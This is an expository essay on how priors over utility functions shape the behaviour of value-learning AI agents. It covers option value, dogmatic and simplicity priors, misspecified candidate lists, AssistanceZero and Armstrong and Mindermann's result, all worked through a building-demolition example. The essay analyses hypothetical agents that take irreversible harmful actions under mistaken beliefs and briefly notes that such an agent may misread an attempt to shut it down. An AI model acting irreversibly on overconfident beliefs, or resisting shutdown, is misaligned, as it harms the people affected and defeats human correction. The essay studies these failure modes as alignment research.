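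"Option value" has two meanings in this literature. The 4.0 in the table is what the OECD calls quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Finance uses the term differently, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*, and in the building example its option value would be 3.1, the amount by which waiting for perfect evidence beats a choice between clearing now and never clearing. An agent that compared 4.0 with the full value of clearing now, 5, would wrongly start the demolition. Traeger's rule adds the 4.1 the agent could get by clearing later without new information, and the total of 8.1 is greater than 5, so the agent should wait.

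### When the built-in caution fails

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers need not program an agent to seek information about what people want. If the agent is uncertain about its reward function and plans ahead, it will investigate the states it is unsure about before acting. He also thinks explicit risk aversion should be unnecessary in principle, though designers might want it as a safety margin. The building agent is an example, since with a prior of 0.90 and good evidence on the way, it waits without being risk-averse. But Shah accepts that uncertainty affects behavior only while the agent has something left to learn, and that an agent with a short time horizon may do better to bet on the most likely goal. How cautious an agent is therefore depends on numbers that its designers could get wrong.

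An overconfident prior is the most direct way for an agent to lose the value of waiting. With a prior of 0.98 on $U_1$, clearing at once is worth 9 and waiting for perfect evidence is worth 8.82, so the agent clears the building. If the designers would have chosen 0.90 after careful thought, the agent gives up 3.1 in expected utility by their estimate, and it loses 40 if $U_2$ is right. Overconfidence makes clearing look better and evidence look less useful, so the more overconfident an agent is, the less willing it is to wait for evidence that could correct it. The option value of perfect evidence is 40 times the probability of $U_2$, so it falls from 4.0 to 0.8 as the prior on $U_1$ rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

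Gathering good evidence may also leave the agent worse off. With a prior of 0.90, perfect evidence gains the agent 3.1 after subtracting the loss from the delay, so the agent would not give up 4 for a survey of the neighbours.

Discounting, which means counting later benefits for less, has a similar effect. If the agent counts a gain next year as half of a gain today, clearing the building after waiting is worth 5 under $U_1$ instead of 9. With a prior of 0.90, waiting for perfect evidence is then worth 4.5, so the agent clears the building at once. If people would feel the loss of the building mostly in later years, discounting also shrinks the loss. If the loss counted as 20 instead of 40, an agent that expected to learn nothing would clear the building at any prior above 0.67.

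The chance to act may not last either. If the demolition permit expires this year, waiting is worth nothing, and the threshold for clearing falls back to 0.80. Somebody who wanted the site cleared could therefore lower the threshold by setting the agent a deadline. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes misses the opportunity altogether. Waiting can also be irreversible, since a neglected roof may collapse before the agent decides.

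In all of these cases, the prospect of learning makes the agent more cautious, but not cautious enough. It can also make the agent less cautious if the irreversible act is the only source of evidence. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the irreversibility effect can disappear under these conditions, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

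The same can happen with the building if nobody will express an opinion until the agent knocks down one wing. Removing the wing is worth +1 under $U_1$ and −4 under $U_2$, and it reveals which utility function is right. Clearing the rest afterwards is worth a further +8 under $U_1$. Knocking down the wing and then following the evidence is worth $9p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$, the prior on $U_1$, exceeds about 0.31. An agent that expected to learn nothing would leave the building alone unless this prior exceeded 0.80. Shah's claim that uncertainty leads to information-seeking also holds here, but the agent does the damage in order to get the information.

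### The dogmatic prior

A prior can also keep an agent from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an extreme example in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their agent is AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. AIXI is uncertain about its environment, whereas a value learner is uncertain about its utility function. Its prior assigns positive probability to every environment in a very broad class that includes all computable ones.

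The construction starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, such as staying in one room forever. Call this policy $\pi$, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments in the class. Leike and Hutter define one more environment, $\nu$, that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. They then build a new mixture that gives $\nu$ most of the weight:

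$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to $\nu$ and about 1% to the ordinary mixture.

While the agent stays in the room, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities to its observations, so the odds remain at about 99 to 1 however long it watches. If it left, it would have at best about a 1% chance of earning the maximum reward of 1, so leaving is worth less than 0.01. Staying has the same expected reward in both environments. It is therefore the only optimal action as long as the agent expects it to earn more than 0.01.

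Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, since the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary policy. Doob's theorem requires observations that can tell the candidate environments apart, and the agent's observations can't, even though the ordinary environments have a positive probability throughout. A single deviation from the policy could prove $\nu$ wrong by yielding a reward above zero, but the agent never deviates. A system that only makes predictions avoids this problem because it observes what happens next whatever it predicted. For such a system, a different universal prior changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant.

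Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the failure to a lack of exploration, which preserves the bias in the prior. One remedy he analyses is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proved that the value of this policy converges to the best value still attainable after any damage the agent has done. But to show that the agent's average regret (its shortfall from the best policy) shrinks to zero, he had to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Demolition violates that assumption. With a prior of 0.3 on $U_1$, a value learner that sampled candidate utility functions in this way would have a 30% chance of clearing the building, although the mean utility of clearing would be −25.

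Much of the idea of a dogmatic prior also applies to utility functions. Suppose that the building agent, with a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$ and 0.10 on $U_2$, can learn which is correct only by spending the year questioning the neighbours. Questioning them has an expected value of 8.1 and clearing the building at once has an expected value of 5, so the agent questions them. Now suppose there is a third candidate, $U_3$, under which questioning the neighbours is worth −1,000 and nothing else matters, and the probabilities of the other two are scaled down in proportion. If the prior on $U_3$ is above about 0.31%, the agent clears the building at once. A dogmatic prior can therefore make an agent reckless as easily as timid.

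The hell environment needed 99% of the prior because AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. Utility functions need not be bounded, so a tiny probability can have the same effect if the penalty is large enough. Dogma about utility may also be harder to disprove. AIXI would see its reward as soon as it left the room, but a value learner usually cannot observe the true utility directly. If it did question the neighbours, it would learn that $U_3$ was wrong only if it treated their reactions as evidence about $U_3$. But people often volunteer what they think, and a neighbour who walks over to say that she'd be glad to answer questions could lower the probability of $U_3$ without the agent having to ask. Designers can therefore weaken this kind of trap by ensuring that some evidence arrives whatever the agent does.

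### Utility functions with no best time to act

An agent may also have reason to keep postponing an action forever. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a single reward, which the agent receives the first time it takes a certain action. If it first takes the action at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$, so it gets 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Acting one step later therefore always earns more, but an agent that always waits another step gets nothing, the worst possible result. As a result, no policy is optimal.

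An agent that can watch the building indefinitely without losing anything by waiting is in much the same position. Another day of evidence never makes its plan worse and may make it better, so it has no reason to stop watching on any particular day.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the total. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. In their example, discounting restores an optimal policy. If the reward counts for 2% less with every step of delay, the best time to act is step 8. But a discount rate high enough to make the agent act promptly may also lead it to clear the building before it has learned what people want.

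### What an agent gains by refining its values

Waiting also gives an agent time to think about what its options involve. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange and at first see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so one way of dividing the orange gives each what they value most. London and Mohseni call this value refinement and model it as splitting one option into more specific versions and working out the value of each.

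Suppose that an agent's best current option, $A$, could turn out to contain two versions worth $u_1$ and $u_2$. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's present valuation equals the average it expects to assign after thinking:

$$U_0(A) = E[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,]$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the agent carries out the version worth $u_1$, given that it does $A$. Once the agent has distinguished the versions, it can pick the better one, and the larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. So refinement has a strictly positive expected value if the agent thinks the versions might differ in value and thinking has no downside. For example, if one way of clearing a site is worth 7 and another is worth 3, an agent that sees only "clear the site", and is equally likely to do it either way, expects 5. After refinement it gets 7.

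Refinement sometimes removes the need to compare the units of different candidate utility functions. London and Mohseni prove that if an agent gives some probability to finding an option that is better on every value, it may find one and can then choose it without weighing the values against each other. For example, moving the old building to another site might clear the land as well as $U_1$ requires and, under $U_2$, please people more than leaving it in place. They also prove that refinement raises both sides' expected payoffs in a standard bargaining problem if the two sides might turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing.

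If thinking carries no penalty and each refinement meets the theorem's conditions, each one adds expected value, so the agent again has no reason to stop. London and Mohseni add a fixed penalty for each refinement and assume that the gains shrink towards zero. The best policy is then to keep refining until the expected gain from the next refinement is less than the penalty.

The theorem gives a value learner less protection than its generality suggests. The expected gain is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, and an agent that is wrongly 98% sure of $U_1$ can satisfy every assumption. The guaranteed gain also comes from choosing between versions of an option, not from finding out whether $U_1$ or $U_2$ is right. Evidence on that question can be worth nothing, as in the case where the evidence was right only 60% of the time. A strictly positive value can also be small. If the agent with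 the old building gains 0.5 from a year of reflection but loses 0.9 from the delay, it will start the demolition without reflecting.

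## Finite lists written by designers

In the building examples, somebody wrote down two or three candidate utility functions and gave each a probability. This is the simplest way to make a prior. Designers can also list features, meaning measurable aspects of an outcome that people might care about, and let the agent learn how much each one matters. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. Their list had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to a laptop. A candidate is a set of weights $\theta$ on these features, and the cost of a movement $x$ is

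$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(x)$$

where $\Phi_i(x)$ measures feature $i$ over the whole movement, and a lower cost is better. The researchers had no information about which weights were likely, so they spread the probability evenly over a grid of them.

Designers can read a short list of candidate utility functions and calculate what the agent would do under each one before they switch the agent on. They can also compare the candidates and put them in common units. Updating is fast, since Bayes' rule needs little more than one multiplication per candidate. The algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues developed for repeated assistance games assume a finite set of possible preferences, and their running time grows only polynomially with the size of that set. But in those games an action affects only the current round, so no mistake is irreversible.

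A list of features also lets a robot learn from less data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains that a robot without one needs a lot of varied human input, because many reward functions fit the same few demonstrations. But it adds that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance.

### A candidate left off the list

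A prior is misspecified if it gives zero probability to the true utility function, and no evidence can then raise that probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving at least a little probability to anything that logic does not rule out, but designers can't assign individual probabilities to candidates they haven't thought of.

The agent's probabilities must still add up to one, so the listed candidates share all of it. Suppose that the observations are independent and that $P(e)$ is the true probability of observing $e$. If a candidate $U$ predicts the probability $Q_U(e)$ instead, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly it predicts:

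$$D(P \,\|\, Q_U) = \sum_e P(e) \log \frac{P(e)}{Q_U(e)}$$

The divergence is zero if the predictions are exactly right. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the main result, which Robert Berk published in 1966: the posterior concentrates on the listed candidates with the smallest divergence. With each observation, the log odds of candidate $A$ over candidate $B$ rise on average by $D(P\|Q_B) - D(P\|Q_A)$. If $A$ predicts even slightly better than $B$, the gains add up without limit. The agent can therefore become almost certain of $A$ even if $A$ predicts badly, as long as the other candidates predict worse.

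This is straightforward for a finite list. For infinite sets of candidates, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that the result needs extra assumptions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect the data they see. The best-fitting candidate then depends on the mix of actions the learner takes, so two agents with the same list could settle on different wrong candidates.

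### Three reasons to clear the building

Suppose the designers of the building agent list three things people might want on the site: flats, a park or a car park. All three require clearing the building, but people want to preserve it, which the designers did not consider. The agent watches visitors, and each candidate utility function gives a probability for each of three possible visitor actions.

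| What people want | Sits on the grass | Parks a car | Asks about flats | Value of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +10 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +6 |
| Car park | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +8 |
| Preservation (not listed) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −40 |

Keeping the building is worth 0 under every candidate utility function. The designers give each listed candidate a probability of one third, so clearing starts with a mean utility of 8.

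Of the first 20 visitors, ten sit on the grass and look at the building, six park their cars and four ask about flats, which matches the true proportions exactly. Each person on the grass triples the odds on the park against either alternative, and each driver triples the odds on the car park in the same way. The odds on the park are now 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81 to 1, against the car park and 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729 to 1, against flats. The agent is 98.6% sure people want a park, and after 40 visitors in the same proportions it is 99.98% sure. Berk's theorem predicts this result because the park has the smallest divergence, at 0.03, compared with 0.25 for the car park and 0.36 for flats.

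The mean utility of clearing has dropped from 8 to about 6. It can't drop below 6, because it is a weighted average of 10, 6 and 8. Waiting has no option value, even for an agent that plans ahead, because no observation could make this agent want to keep the building, and it can decide what to build after the demolition. An agent with a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, by contrast, would wait a year for good evidence.

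Including preservation in the list with a small prior probability would help only slowly. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the agent would need to observe about 130 visitors in the true proportions before it stopped preferring to clear the building, because the park candidate predicts their behaviour nearly as well as the preservation candidate does. An agent that acted on its current mean utility would have cleared the site long before then.

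### A catch-all candidate

Designers can reserve some probability for "none of these", but the agent then needs to know how likely each observation is if none of the listed candidates is right. The statistician George Barnard raised this objection in an exchange with Lindley, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Lindley replied that a posterior compares the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". That is a reasonable answer for a scientist, but the agent may have done something irreversible to the building by then.

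Designers still face this problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that averages the conclusions drawn from a list of views about consciousness. Its developers considered adding an unknown theory to the list, but could not say what probability to give it or what it would predict.

A simple catch-all treats every observation as equally likely. Suppose the building agent's designers give it a prior of 20%, divide the rest equally among the three listed candidates, and value clearing at −40 under the catch-all. Clearing then has a mean utility of $0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 40 = -1.6$, so the agent keeps the building. After 20 visitors in the true proportions, the catch-all has risen to about 26%, because the flats and car park candidates have lost nearly all their probability. But the park candidate predicts the visitors better than the catch-all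 does, so the catch-all falls to 14% after 40 visitors and 7% after 60. By then, evidence from people who love the building has led the agent to favour clearing it, so the catch-all has only delayed the demolition.

The designers must also choose the catch-all's utilities. If it assigns every action a utility of 0, it never changes the agent's choice. If it assigns clearing a utility of −10,000, giving the catch-all a probability of 0.1% is enough to stop the agent from clearing any building, even one about to collapse into the street. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) develops a version of expected utility theory in which a decision maker assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to those consequences. The theory derives these numbers from the decision maker's choices, but a value learner can't make choices until its designers have supplied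 the numbers.

Lindley suggested adding candidates later, and the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn worked out rules for doing so. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee of converging on the truth, because an agent could keep adding false hypotheses forever, each tailored to the evidence already seen. The paper's remedy limits the prior of each new hypothesis and treats the hypothesis as having predicted past observations exactly as well as the agent did. If a neighbour proposed preservation after 40 visitors, those visitors would not count in its favour.

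### Detecting that no candidate fits

An agent may be able to tell that something is missing from its list without knowing what it is. Bobu and colleagues assume that people choose movements with low costs, but imperfectly:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, the person nearly always picks the best movement. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with $\theta$. A candidate that explains a demonstration well gets a high $\beta$. If the estimated $\beta$ is low for every candidate, the person probably cares about something that isn't on the list.

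To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot's list of candidates included keeping the cup away from the laptop, but not keeping it away from the person's body. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right candidate after ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every candidate. But in another test, with a different starting position, some movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.

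The building agent would have the same problem. If people wanted a park, 12 of the first 20 visitors should have sat on the grass, and ten did. Chance easily produces a gap of two. If half of 400 visitors sat on the grass, the count would be 200 instead of the expected 240. That gap is about four standard deviations, which is hard to put down to chance.

How the robot responds to a poor fit matters as much as detecting it. If $\beta$ is zero, every candidate predicts the demonstration equally well, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot carries on as if nobody had intervened. In a study of 12 people who physically corrected the arm, a robot that estimated its confidence had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push when the correction concerned something that wasn't on the robot's list. There was no significant difference when the correction concerned a listed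 feature. But if the prior favours demolition, ignoring a puzzling correction means going ahead with the demolition. Bobu and colleagues also describe the option of having the robot stop and ask whenever confidence is low for every candidate. That would be safer for the building, although the agent would have to notice the poor fit before it started work. An agent with a misspecified prior may also misinterpret an attempt to shut it down.

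Once the robot has found a gap, people can teach it the missing feature. In Bobu and colleagues' 2022 method, the person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example outwards from directly above a laptop. A neural network learns the feature from several such movements, and the robot adds it to the list. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a robot may mistake a feature it has learned badly for one that is missing. The list would then keep growing, and the robot could pick up accidental correlations. The paper's method distinguishes the two cases and retrains the existing feature when necessary.

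Even a listed feature can be hard to learn about if people ignore it while demonstrating a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat wide variation between demonstrations as a sign of this. If people carry a cup at very different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation and with a real arm, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences significantly better than random ones. However, the robot can ask only about features on its list, even if a language model helped write it.

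### AssistanceZero

Designers can define a structure that generates a very large number of candidate goals instead of writing out each one. The largest worked example is AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant for Minecraft that Laidlaw and colleagues trained. Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, but its game has more than 10<sup>400</sup>, because a goal specifies one of ten block types, including air, for every location in a three-dimensional grid.

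Nobody could assign that many probabilities by hand. The researchers instead drew goals from a dataset of houses that people had built when asked to make any house they liked. A neural network learned to predict which type of block belongs in each location, given everything the player and the assistant have done so far. Its predictions before anyone has acted serve as the prior. To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible continuations of the game and averages the reward over the predicted goals, so it maximises mean utility.

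Placing or breaking a block gains one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If the probability of being right is $q$, the expected immediate reward is $2q - 1$, which is positive when the action is more likely right than wrong. Some early actions meet this condition even when the assistant knows little about the goal. In one game, the assistant watched the player outline the foundation and then dug it out. Decorations require much more specific information.

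Even with a good prior, the assistant's usefulness depended on the training algorithm. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns the two tasks separately. With a simulated player, it built 27% of the house on average and reduced the player's own building actions from 200 to 158. Sixteen study participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

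The houses in these tests were new to the assistant, but they came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the prior suited them well. The results are weak evidence of how the assistant would do with players who want an unusual house, and it has no candidate goal for a player who would rather build alone. The stakes were also low, since anyone can break a misplaced block. If a wrong block permanently lost 40 points instead of one point, the assistant would need to be almost 98% sure before placing it.

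A bigger list may still become outdated. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed description of values will fail to fit some situations that a capable system creates. For example, designers might define consent as explicit approval, but people who have come to trust an assistant may approve things they would once have refused. This objection applies to descriptions that nobody can revise, so it has less force against a list that people can extend, provided they do so before the agent takes an irreversible action.

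## Weighting utility functions by simplicity

Designers who list candidate utility functions can always forget one. They could instead include every utility function that a computer program can calculate and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior of this kind for prediction in the 1960s.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) defines a universal prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of complexity. For utility functions, this simplicity prior is

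$$P(U) = \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $2^{-K(U)}$ over all computable utility functions. The sum is finite if no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, because a result called Kraft's inequality then keeps it at or below one.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the universal prior as a way to combine Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. For a value learner, Epicurus's principle prevents a utility function from being left out because no designer thought of it. For example, if people want to preserve an old building, and some program can compute how much they want it, that utility function has a prior above zero.

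### What simplicity costs

No program can compute $K$ for every utility function. A program shorter than any found so far may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually output the utility function. A real agent would have to approximate the prior, for example by considering only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that changing the language adds at most a constant to the complexity of any string, and that the constant is small for reasonable languages. But even a few bits, fewer than the eight in one character of ordinary text, can determine a value learner's first action. The agent with the old building clears it if the odds on $U_1$, which favours clearing, are better than 4 to 1, or better than 40 to 1 if it could get perfect evidence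 by waiting a year. The odds are 8 to 1 if the program for $U_1$ is three bits shorter than the one for $U_2$, and 64 to 1 if it is six bits shorter.

A badly chosen language can make the agent nearly certain of any computable candidate. Suppose a language encodes $U_1$ as the single bit 0 and starts every other program with ten 1s. All the other candidates have a total weight of at most $2^{-10}$, compared with 1/2 for $U_1$, so the agent is more than 99.8% sure of $U_1$ before it has seen anything.

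Complex human values would start with a tiny weight in any ordinary description language. If the true utility function needs 1,000 bits more than a simpler rival, about as much as 125 characters of text, the prior odds against it are $2^{1000}$ to 1. An agent that only makes predictions can tolerate this. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, its predictions deviate from the truth by a total of at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the true hypothesis. About 630 observations that each triple the odds in favor of the true function would overcome the 1,000-bit difference. But an agent that acts on its beliefs can destroy a building with one early mistake, before it has made those observations.

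It is also unclear why true values should be simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether preferring simpler hypotheses leads to good decisions, and its author knows of no serious foundation for believing that they are more likely to be true. The success of simple theories in physics gives some support for preferring them there, but what people want is the product of evolution, culture and personal history, so the case for simplicity is weaker for values.

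### A utility function and its opposite

To turn a program for $U$ into one for its negative, $-U$, you only have to add an instruction that flips the sign of the result. The same instruction turns $-U$ back into $U$, so for some small constant $c$,

$$|K(U) - K(-U)| \le c$$

If $c$ is 5 bits, the prior odds between a utility function and its opposite are at most 32 to 1 in either direction, however complex the function is. A prior that gives human values a weight of around $2^{-1000}$ therefore gives the opposite values a weight within a factor of 32 of that.

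The two candidates largely cancel out in the mean utility. Together they contribute $[P(U) - P(-U)]\,U$, which is zero if their weights are equal. Any remainder depends on which candidate happens to be slightly shorter in the designers' language. Designers could make the weights exactly equal by using a language in which every program starts with a bit for the sign. If the utilities are bounded, every action then has a mean utility of zero, and an agent that expects to learn nothing is indifferent between clearing the building and keeping it.

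Leike and Hutter constructed a similar case, which they call the indifference prior, for AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner. If AIXI maximizes reward over only its first $m$ steps, they can choose a language in which every program begins with $m$ extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all settings of these bits, the agent's observations don't depend on its actions. Every policy is then optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

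A value learner with a symmetric prior would do better if it expected to learn the sign of the utility function. It would then keep the building, because clearing it would still be possible later. But learning the sign requires evidence that distinguishes a utility function from its opposite.

Small alterations to a utility function also add little complexity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People rate the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight and at 0 if both turn and crash. Another utility function matches people's ratings of every outcome except the crash, which it rates at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no outcome as perfect, any training process that tolerates even one such difference can accept a utility function whose maximisation leads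 to the worst outcome.

A simplicity prior includes these altered copies, but averaging can make them harmless. Suppose the only candidates are the original and a copy that favours the crash and takes two more bits to specify. The original then has a probability of 0.8 and the copy 0.2, so the mean utility is 0.2 for a crash and 0.9 for letting both trains go straight. The agent avoids the crash because the copy can't assign it a utility above 1.

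### Stakes that grow faster than the penalty

Without such a limit, very large stakes need only slightly longer programs. To multiply a utility function by $2^n$, a program needs to contain the number $n$. Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and marking where the number ends takes about as many again. Therefore

$$K(2^n U) \le K(U) + 2\log_2 n + c$$

where $c$ is again a small constant. The extra $2\log_2 n$ bits divide the weight by about $n^2$, but the utilities are $2^n$ times as large. Leaving out the constants, the contribution to the mean utility grows like this:

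| $n$ | Utilities multiplied by | Prior divided by | Contribution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,500 | 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

At the railway junction, about seven more bits are enough to raise the value the copy assigns to a crash from 1 to 1,024. The copy's probability falls to about 1 in 500, but the crash now has a mean utility of about 2, so the agent crashes the trains.

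The prior includes $2^n U$ and $-2^n U$ for every $n$, so the sum has terms of both signs that grow without limit, and it has no meaningful total. If the agent considers only programs up to some maximum length, the total is finite, but the candidates with the largest numbers dominate it. Raising the maximum length by a few bits could bring in a larger number with the opposite sign and reverse the agent's decision about the building.

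Watching people may not rule out these candidates. Someone who always takes the best available action behaves the same way whether her utility function is $U$ or $2^n U$, so observing her does not change the relative odds of the two functions.

The mean does converge if the same bounds apply to all the candidates, such as when every utility lies between 0 and 1. It isn't enough for each candidate to have its own bounds, since every $2^n U$ is bounded if $U$ is. To set common bounds, the designers have to choose units for the candidates. They could stretch each candidate to fill the whole range, but in MacAskill and colleagues' example, this makes one lie as bad as 10 billion lives of agony. Common bounds also don't solve the problem of opposites, since $1 - U$ also lies between 0 and 1 and is about as simple as $U$.

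### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved two related results about an agent that has one fixed utility function but is uncertain about its environment. The results therefore do not directly describe a prior over utility functions.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers, which the agent has tested on finitely many inputs. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and these probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable rate. A simplicity prior meets this condition. De Blanc proved that if the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utility of an untested input converges only if the utility function is bounded.

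De Blanc's proof uses a sequence of environments that return larger and larger numbers. The outputs of short programs can grow faster than any computable function. He used this fact to find environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected utility is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and assigns utility to its whole endless sequence of perceptions. If a program can find sequences with utilities above any given number, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find sequences with utilities below any given number, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Both results hold after any finite number of observations, so the agent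 can't solve the problem by observing more.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the result. The utility function could depend on the world instead of on perceptions, though expected utility might still diverge. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have an uncomputable utility function. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. A value learner with simplicity priors over both environments and utility functions has to keep the sums over both from diverging. Bounding each candidate utility function separately meets de Blanc's condition, but the mean over candidates still diverges unless they share the same bounds.

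### Explaining what a person does

People don't always do what is best for them, so an agent that learns from their behaviour has to infer both what they want and how they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent how a person pursues what they want with a planner, $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, which gives an action for every situation. They assume the agent already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

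Any reward function can explain a policy $\pi$ if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple pairs does not solve this problem, because three absurd pairs are among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows $\pi$ | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
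| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The person always does exactly what they want |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | The person always does exactly what they don't want |

The proof compares the complexity of each pair with that of the policy. If a pair explains the policy, applying its planner to its reward function computes the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few simple instructions, so it can't be much more complex than the policy. All three absurd pairs are therefore within a constant of the minimum complexity. The argument assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as flipping a sign and picking the largest number have short programs.

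Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the planner that always follows $\pi$ takes about as long to run as $\pi$ does. The result extends to the other two pairs if the planner can read the program for the reward function.

The same argument applies to opposite reward functions. Any planner $p$ has a reversed planner $-p$, defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to the reversed reward function $-R$ flips the sign a second time and returns $p(R)$, the original policy. A person who sensibly pursues what they want therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and systematically works against getting it. The two explanations differ in complexity by only a few bits, and no observation of the person's choices can change their relative odds.

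Suppose a neighbour photographs the old building every day. Under one explanation, she would lose 40 units of utility if the agent cleared it. Under the reversed explanation, she would gain 40, but she always acts against her own preferences. If these are the only two explanations and the reversed one is one bit shorter, its probability stays at two thirds however many photographs she takes. The agent then clears the building, because doing so has a mean utility of about 13.

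Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. One reason they give is that such an explanation has to contain detailed information about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is for chocolate and for wine.

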